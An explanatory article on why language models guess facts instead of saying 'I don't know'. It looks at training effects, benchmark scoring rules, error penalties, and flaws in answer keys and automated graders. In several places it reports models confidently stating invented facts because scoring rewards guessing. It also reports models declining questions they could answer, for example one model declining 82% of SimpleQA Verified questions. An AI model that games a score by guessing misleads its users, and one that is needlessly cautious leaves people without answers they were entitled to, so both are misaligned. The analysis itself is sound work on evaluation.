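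Replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented much of this. With training stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct answers from 43% to 36%. This fits a later finding by Kang and colleagues, as reported by Gekhman and colleagues, that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the responses they saw for unfamiliar training examples. A model trained on confident answers to such examples therefore answers unfamiliar questions confidently too.

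*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another effect, in which names from newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Fine-tuning may therefore influence both whether a model invents a name and which name it invents.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on one type of task. Their strongest effects also took far more passes through the data than the best accuracy did.

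### Rewarding reasoning that contains false facts

Reasoning models can also come to answer instead of abstaining by learning from false statements in their own reasoning. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole response more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

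Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured how much of this false material a model retains. They trained six open models, from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and QuALITY covers articles and stories, which the models were first trained on in additional pretraining. For each training question, the researchers took a response with the right final answer and had another model pick out a false statement from the response's reasoning. Roughly 27% to 55% of the reasoning sentences contained such statements.

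They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three other plausible answers. They gave the question to versions of the model saved at different points in training, and calculated a memorization score:

memorization score = average rate of choosing the falsehood after the model trained on it − rate just before

The score averaged 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups concern different questions, and training on a question could make any related statement more familiar. Comparing false statements from rewarded and unrewarded responses to the same question would better isolate the effect of the reward.

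Reasoning models often propose an idea and then reject it, which is useful in mathematics. But on TriviaQA, the models memorized false statements they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as those they had not retracted.

The effect was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the training algorithm, GRPO, causes this because it compares several responses to the same question and gives a correct response more weight when correct responses are rare. Under the standard formula, if one response in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6, and if seven are correct, each gets about 0.4. Training would therefore reinforce a false statement especially strongly when it appears in a rare correct response to a question about an obscure fact.

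Training also made the models less likely to reject the falsehoods. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the training step. Choosing "None of the above" is a narrow form of abstention, and a model that picks a falsehood from a list more often won't necessarily state it unprompted in conversation. But the probability of the models writing the false statements also rose sharply after the training step and stayed higher.

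The model largely retained the memorized falsehoods after a second pass through the data. Penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point, a common safeguard, lowered the score on QuALITY by only about half a point. Developers could instead check each statement in the reasoning and reward only accurate ones, but this takes a lot of resources for long responses. It could also discourage a model from considering wrong ideas and then rejecting them, a habit that helps it with other tasks.

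## Scoring rules that reward or discourage guessing

Developers choose between training methods partly by the resulting models' benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses will usually rank above an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

### Why guessing pays

Under *binary grading*, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above 0. A model that guesses 10,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 27 right and score about 27 points more than a model that abstains, despite giving about 9,973 false answers.

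Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Every question has some response that earns the point, so at least one response must have a positive chance of earning it, while abstentions have none. The proof doesn't depend on how the model finds its answers, so a model that can search the web still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

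"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10, but its scoring guide may still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

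Several separate tests for invented answers exist, but Kalai and colleagues don't expect them to change much. They contrast invented answers with a model's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to correct that habit, they argue, because dropping the word doesn't affect a model's other scores. Abstaining does affect them, so a single test that rewards it may be outweighed by all the benchmarks that don't. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

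The survey is good evidence of what benchmarks reward, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much those rewards contribute to models' guessing. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since the small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained invented values without any reward for guessing.

### How large the penalty has to be

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs an *error penalty* of k points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

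p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A test designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should therefore set the penalty at

k = t/(1 − t)

| Error penalty | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, at which answering has a better expected score than abstaining once confidence exceeds about 67%, not 75%.

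School and university exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth zero points on average. Examiners can also discourage guessing without deducting points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer 0, answering raises the expected score only when the test-taker's confidence is above t.

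A heavier penalty also increases the effect of mistakes in the answer key, since a model loses 1 + k points when the grader marks its correct answer wrong.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Many tests of invented answers already penalize errors, but most don't include the size of the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target*, t, to each question. The prompt would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0, the instruction could be to give a best guess.

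An example shows why it matters whether the model knows the penalty. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 30, and it can tell which questions are which. These are its expected scores under three strategies:

| Strategy | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 59 | 18 | −64 | −310 |
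| Answer only the 40 surest questions | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Adjust to the stated penalty | 59 | 42 | 32 | 20 |

If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, the developer has to guess whether a bold or a cautious model will score best, and the answer varies from test to test. If the prompt does state it, a model that adjusts how readily it answers can score best at every penalty. The exact choice of t then matters less, and Kalai and colleagues say it could even be random.

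They call this ability to adjust *behavioral calibration*. Testers can check it by running the same questions with several values of t. As t rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right. It never has to state a probability, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

The model still needs a good internal estimate of its chances of being right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test in which models gave their best guess and a percentage for their confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models were consistently overconfident. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. OpenAI also asked each question 100 times and counted how often each answer came up. For o1-preview,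 the best calibrated of the models, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. So a model's repeated answers can contain usable information about its uncertainty even when its stated percentages are inaccurate. These models date from 2024, and Kalai and colleagues did not test whether newer ones adjust to a stated penalty.

Another open question is which tests should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in mainstream benchmarks and name SWE-bench as an example. Artificial Analysis takes a narrower view in its launch post for AA-Omniscience, arguing that models should never make up factual information, but that an attempt which might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new software features. The difference seems to lie mostly in how easy the output is to check. A programmer can run tests on a proposed fix and discard it if it fails,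 but someone who receives a plausible birthday has to find a source to learn that it is wrong. A bug that the tests miss is also harder to notice, so some penalty may make sense for code too.

### One set of answers, several scores

SimpleQA, the source of OpenAI's confidence results, is also convenient for comparing scoring rules. People hired by OpenAI wrote its 4,326 short questions, and most of the questions had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

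In their OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on this test. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

The table applies the common scoring rules to these results, where n is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and w the number of wrong ones:

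| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c/n | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c/(c + w) | 46% | 24% |
| F-score | 2c/(n + c + w) | 30% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | w/(n − c) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 100 × (c − w)/n | −4 | −51 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | 100 × (c − 3w)/n | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini only on accuracy. Per 100 questions, it gave two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. A user would prefer o4-mini only if they considered a wrong answer less than 2/49 (about 1/25) as bad as a correct answer is good. Both models' net scores are negative, so by that measure either would have done better to abstain on every question.

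Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite weakness to plain accuracy, because a model can score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of and abstaining on the rest.

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of those two measures, an average that stays low if either is low. It still rewards a good deal of guessing, because an extra answer raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is about 15%. The threshold never exceeds 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, so they gain from less likely guesses than strong models do.

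The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. It estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, and is easy to confuse with the share of its answers that are wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 wrong, so 54% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate was only 33% because the 52 questions it didn't answer also count as not correct.

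The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it can make a very good model look terrible. A model with 95 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 5/5, or 100%. So does a model with 5 correct answers and 95 wrong ones. A third model gets 10 right and 9 wrong and abstains on the other 81. Its rate is only 10%, although nearly half of its answers are false. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the three models' net scores are 90, −90 and 1.

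The share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right can rise when the model improves. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had correctly answered one of the 52 questions it declined, it would have answered 26 of the remaining 77 wrongly, instead of 26 of 78. This rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or depended too much on one text. For example, it turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python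 3.13 documentation. To make sure the questions were difficult, Artificial Analysis also tried them on models from several companies.

The answers are mostly names, numbers, dates and places. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (the answer is Faulkner County). Models answer without documents or tools. The prompt tells them that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong answer, but unlike the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose, it doesn't state the penalty.

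The main measure is the net score with a penalty of 1, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100. The grader can also mark an answer as partly correct, such as "25" when the recorded answer is "24.8". Such answers neither add to nor subtract from the net score, but Artificial Analysis includes them among the responses that were not correct when it calculates the hallucination rate.

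Two tests that use the same scoring formula can grade a hedged answer differently. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). If a model names Weghorst but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too and isn't sure, OpenAI counts the response as wrong. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions give the example of a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should count this as an abstention, even though one of the names is wrong. A model that tends to hedge may therefore have a lower error rate on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA without behaving any differently.

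At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above 0. The table shows four of the 36. Artificial Analysis published the accuracies, the hallucination rates and the first net score. The other net scores are calculated as accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy).

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
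| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 finished well behind Grok 4 because it guessed more. Claude 4.5 Haiku also finished ahead of GPT-5, even though it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

By September 2026, the highest accuracy on the same questions had risen from 39% to 67.2%. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as the original. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that no longer separated the leading models and the 600 it had published, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easier questions are gone.

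### The most accurate models still guess

The autumn 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists different winners for accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. It names only the top three for each, so "about", "below" and "at most" in the table mark values inferred from the published scores and rankings:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
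| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 66% at most | about 53% at most | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | below 50% | 4% | 46 at most |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly but ranks third on net score because it gets about 22 of every 100 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 9 fewer right per 100, but only 4 or 5 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon guesses least but doesn't rank first on net score because it answers too few questions correctly.

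A model that knows little can still have a very low hallucination rate if it abstains on nearly every question it would get wrong. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original version was 1%, according to Artificial Analysis, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

Accuracy and guessing can change independently between successive models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on the original questions rose from 65.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% with Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score stayed at about 43. It would therefore seem better than Fable 5 if judged only on accuracy and worse if judged only on hallucination rate.

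At maximum effort, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported no loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore make a model guess much less without losing correct answers, even though most benchmarks don't reward this.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 guessed more often when it lacked the answer, but its correct answers increased by more than its wrong ones.

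### Abstention in combined rankings

Many people see only a combined ranking, so the weight it gives to each measure matters. The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. The HLE-Diamond prompt asks each model to state its confidence, but Artificial Analysis scores only whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer given with 10% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%.

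Adding the hallucination rate to accuracy has an odd side effect. Take a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, which is close to Claude Fable 5.1's results. Its contribution to the Index is

10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) ≈ 8.36

If the model then answers one of its 10 declined questions correctly, the contribution becomes

10 × 0.69 + 5 × (1 − 22/31) ≈ 8.35

The extra correct answer slightly lowers the total, because the same 22 wrong answers now make up a larger share of the responses that were not correct. The net score avoids this flaw because each extra correct answer adds the same amount to it.

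Other tests are starting to let models abstain. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for models that make decisions, which includes a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline.

### Do penalties make models too cautious?

A model that refuses every question gets a net score of 0. When AA-Omniscience launched, that score would have ranked fourth out of 36, ahead of models that answered many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis acknowledges the problem but notes that no model behaved this way. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Artificial Analysis suggests that a future version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, and answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence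 was above 33%.

A model that refused every question would have placed fourth, but that rank depended as much on the questions as on the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis had chosen questions that the leading models of the time found hard, so most models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. On an easy test, a model that refused every question would finish last. By October 2026 the leading net scores were around 50, and such a model would no longer have placed near the top.

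Whatever the penalty, a model loses a point by declining a question it would certainly get right. The penalty changes how it should treat uncertain answers. In the earlier example with 100 questions, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 leads the model to skip the 30 questions on which it has a 60% chance of being right. That avoids 12 wrong answers but sacrifices 18 correct ones, which would be sensible for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems and users.

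The objection is stronger for models that judge their own knowledge poorly. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and can't tell which answers are right, a penalty of 3 per wrong answer makes refusing every question its best strategy. Real models can do better than that, but they lose some correct answers when they learn to abstain. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar facts, it avoided about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost, which raises the net score at any penalty above about 0.2. With binary grading, the same training lowers the score by 7 points.

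Testers can measure needless abstention by asking a model for its best guess on the questions it declined. If it gets many of them right, it is too cautious for the penalty for wrong answers. A single net score can't show this, because a model that declines questions it could answer may score the same as one that can answer fewer questions but is better at choosing which to decline.

These scoring rules give no credit for an answer that is true but less specific. If a model doesn't know the day of Kalai's birthday but does know the season, "sometime in autumn" would be more useful than "I don't know". SimpleQA's rules would count it as not attempted, because it neither gives the full date nor contradicts it. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedges, omitted details and requests for clarification, but they defend it as a practical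 improvement on using only correct and wrong.

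## Errors in answer keys and automatic graders

All of these scores assume that the gold answer is right and that the grader compares it with the response correctly. Both assumptions fail on some questions, and the failures push scores in different directions:

| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answer | The key gives a birth year of 1912, but the right year is 1911 | Too low for a model that knows the truth, too high for one that repeats the mistake |
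| Outdated gold answer | The key names a television character's partner from an earlier season | Too low for models with newer information |
| Several correct answers | A car appeared at a fair in both 2014 and 2015, but the key gives one year | Too low |
| Spelling variant or alias | "Natasha Obama" for Sasha Obama | Too low if the grader is strict; a lenient one may accept a different person |
| Shared name | A model describes another mathematician called Wei Zhang | Too high if the grader doesn't notice, too low if the question fits both people and the key covers one |
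| Less precise answer | "Autumn 1911" for 14 October 1911 | Too low if the grader marks it wrong, too high if it marks it correct |
| Hedged answer | A model names two candidates, one of them right | Either way, depending on the grader's instructions |
| Lucky guess | A model guesses a year and happens to be right | Too high |

Under SimpleQA's rules, "autumn 1911" counts as an abstention if the date in the answer key is 14 October 1911, but as a wrong answer if it is 3 March 1911.

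Lucky guesses can make a score overstate how much a model has learned, even when the grader makes no mistakes. If the answer is a year and the model can infer the decade, a guess has about a 1 in 10 chance of being right. A model that guessed on a thousand such questions would get about 100 points for facts it hasn't learned.

### How OpenAI checked SimpleQA's answers

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI tried to keep these problems out of SimpleQA. Question writers had to make sure that each question had a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and a law firm, so the writer had to ask for either the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season.

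Each trainer supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, chosen at random. The grader marked 56 of these answers as incorrect, and the researchers looked into each one:

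| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The question or its gold answer was faulty | 28 |
| The grader marked a right answer wrong | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |

Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the 4,326 questions, or roughly 120, are faulty. Some are ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagree, as Wikipedia and History.com do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The car in the table above, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, led to a real error of this kind.

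The true share may be higher, because the researchers examined only the answers that the grader had marked wrong. If the third trainer's answer matched a wrong gold answer, nobody would have noticed. This could easily happen when everyone reads the same page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Requiring two websites helps less when one has copied from the other.

Selecting difficult questions also tends to select faulty ones. SimpleQA's trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong. If the gold answer is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 draft questions have a wrong gold answer, and the filter keeps 40% of the sound questions and all of the faulty ones. That leaves 3,960 sound questions and 100 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 1% to about 2.5%. A second trainer's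 check came after this filter and should have removed many of the faulty questions. The risk is similar in the FACTS recall test, which kept only questions that five models had all failed.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In 2025, Google released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page about its own runs of the test, Google removed very similar questions, balanced the topics and made the answer key more accurate. It also favored questions that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dates fell from 33% of the answers to 22%, while places rose from 10% to 15%.

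Google also rewrote the grader's instructions, especially for numbers. OpenAI had told its grader to require a match to the last significant figure of the answer key. For a key of "120k", 115k and 124k were correct and 113k was wrong. This was too strict for keys with many digits. For example, the grader rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key gave 2,111,578. One example in the instructions also contradicted the rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres.

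SimpleQA Verified instead gives an acceptable range with each numeric answer. Google sorted about 200 of these answers into four groups:

| Type of answer | Margin | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts and other exact quantities | None | 44% |
| Mostly quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes and other answers that are not quantities | Not applicable | 8% |

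Any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now counts as correct for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle. The change corrects an unfair mark, but it also lets a model pass with only a rough estimate of a little over two million a year, even though the question calls for the exact number.

Google's new instructions are also more lenient about hedging than OpenAI's. Suppose a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and offers three pairs of names, one of them right, without choosing. Under OpenAI's instructions, the grader marks this wrong, but under Google's it counts this as an abstention. If the model settles on one answer, the grader grades that answer.

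Google's grader also ignores any extra detail that doesn't contradict the gold answer, so a model isn't penalized for inventing one alongside a right answer. In one model's answer, the organizers of a 1989 cycle race in Cape Town had shortened it to 103 kilometres because of extreme heat. The acceptable range was 103 to 107 kilometres, so the answer was correct whether or not heat was the reason.

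The average F-score of 13 models was almost the same on both sets, but some models' scores changed by several points. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9, while GPT-4o lost 3.5, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. These changes don't measure how much the old key distorted the scores, because removing faulty questions made the test easier while selecting difficult ones made it harder. GPT-4o was one of the models Google used to select the difficult questions, so its score would probably have fallen even if the original key had been perfect. The two Claude models may have lost points because they share gaps in knowledge with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Google also used to select questions.

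### People with few sources

A wrong birthday for Einstein would be easy to spot, because hundreds of independent sources give the right one. For an obscure person there may be only an obituary and a staff page, and if they conflict, a question writer has no good way to tell which is right. The grader can't resolve the conflict from what it learned in training either, since it is usually a language model with similar gaps. People with the same name are also harder to tell apart when little is known about any of them.

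In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, addressed the lack of sources by testing models on his own life. He sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked every false statement himself. He knows of nobody else with his name, so the models could not have confused him with a namesake. He says he tested 29 models, but his results list 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no false statements, and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

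Many of the models' mistakes about the researcher were plausible enough to fool anyone but him. GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and several models moved his 2008 doctorate to 2007 or 2009. Grok 4 named the wrong supervisor. Other models invented research groups with acronyms, such as a "Software Technology research group" called SOFT. DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, a tool that his former students built without him. A grader working from web pages might well have accepted that claim.

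The results cover only one person. They also favor models that write little, because Monperrus counted false statements without dividing by length. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no mistakes, while gpt-oss-20b wrote about eight times as much and made the most. Marking by hand can also produce errors, as Monperrus reports eight false statements for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another.

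He then tested five models as graders by giving them his list of false statements and asking which ones appeared in each biography. Only 25% of the matches that GPT-4o mini reported were right, and it found 34% of the false statements. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 99% and 88%. Gemini 3 Pro had made four false statements in its own biography of Monperrus, but it could grade without recalling the correct facts because it had the list. A grader of this kind can't catch an invented claim that isn't on the list.

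Li and Shi's NameRank test needs a stricter grader, because its open question about each person allows many true answers. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, receives a reference biography but may also use information from its training. It may use any of that information to reject a statement, but may credit a statement only if it can confirm it. For medalists and other people about whom it is unlikely to have individual information, it may credit only facts in the reference biography and major, widely documented achievements. If the question is about one Wei Zhang, an accurate biography of another gets no credit.

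Li and Shi also tried a cheaper method, which scored each response by how similar its meaning was to the reference biography. Responses that showed real recognition averaged 0.88, and other responses that gave an answer averaged 0.80. The scores overlapped too much to separate the two groups, because an invented biography of a computer scientist usually resembles the real one if it gets the field right.

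To see how much the choice of grader matters, they had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 mark 538 of the same responses. These are the shares that each grader counted as recognition:

| Group | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 95% | 93% | 77% |
| Computer science faculty | 58% | 62% | 28% |
| Less prominent researchers | 42% | 40% | 18% |
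| Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists | 12% | 15% | 3% |

All three graders rank the groups in the same order. Li and Shi describe GPT-5.1 as stricter by a fairly uniform 15 points or so, but the proportional difference varies widely between groups. GPT-5.1 credited about four-fifths as many responses as Gemini did for named methods, but less than half as many for the less prominent researchers, so changing the grader can more than double the score for that group. The comparison doesn't show which grader is right.

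### How often graders agree with people

Older tests compared text strings, which fails whenever a model words a correct answer differently. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured the effect on six benchmarks with 12 prompt wordings. On one multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt when graded by an automatic method that didn't use a language model. It stayed close to 90% when a language model did the grading.

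Language models usually grade short factual answers the same way people do. In an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with a human on 98.0% of responses to questions with a single answer and 99.3% of responses to questions with several answers.

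Model graders agree with people less often when answers are longer or can be incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, a model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Another 10.8% were answers that people considered correct but the grader rejected, some because they were not specific enough. The grader accepted answers that people considered wrong in only 0.9% of cases. As a result, it gave GPT-4o a score of 62%, when people would have given it 72%.

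Automatic checkers that compare statements with documents or web pages show the same bias against true statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that people confirmed 97% of a checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), fewer than half of the 606 claims a checker rejected were real errors. The checker was wrong about 235, and another 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines.

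Percentage agreement can flatter a grader, because two graders will often agree by chance. If both accept 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the NameRank comparison, Gemini accepted 57% of the responses and GPT-5.1 accepted 42%, so they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. They actually agreed on 84%, which gives a kappa of about 0.69. Gemini and Claude agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.89.

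### What a 3% error does to a score

Suppose a grader gives the wrong mark to a random 3% of responses. Model A answers 4% of 1,000 questions wrongly, model B answers 40% wrongly, and neither abstains:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 400 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 29 | 18 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 1 | 12 |
| Answers marked wrong | 68 | 406 |

Model B's measured error rate is 40.6%, close to the truth. Model A's is 6.8%, about 70% too high, and 29 of its 68 supposed errors are right answers. In general, if w is the true error rate and g is the share of wrong marks, then

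measured error rate = w(1 − g) + (1 − w)g

Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, so that every response to them is marked wrong, model A's measured rate is 6.9% and model B's is 41.8%.

The same errors make improvements in accurate models look smaller than they are. If model A's true error rate is halved from 4% to 2%, its measured rate falls by only 28%, from 6.8% to 4.9%.

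Random grading errors that affect every model equally don't change the expected ranking. But grading errors can depend on how a model writes. A model that often gives nicknames, rounds numbers or hedges may lose more points than one that uses the answer key's wording. Among models with error rates of a few percent, this effect could outweigh a real difference in knowledge.

### Leaked questions

Public test questions and their answers can end up in a model's training text. The model may then correctly answer a question about an obscure award even if it knows no more about obscure awards than other models do. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

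Questions with wrong answers in the key can help detect whether the key leaked into a model's training data. A model that has learned the correct answers should be marked wrong on these questions, so one that often gives the key's wrong answers may have learned the key. It may instead have learned the same mistakes from the websites that the question writers used.

On about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA and two other benchmarks, AI agents that search the web found copies of the datasets, including the answers, on the website Hugging Face. A closed-book test rules out searching, but developers can still pick up the same copies when they collect training text from the web.

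### How the wording of the prompt changes the result

When Epoch AI asked SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, so the scores depended on how often models declined to answer as well as on their knowledge. In August 2026, after trying nine instructions on 12 models, it began to tell models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and to ask for their single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to less than 1%.

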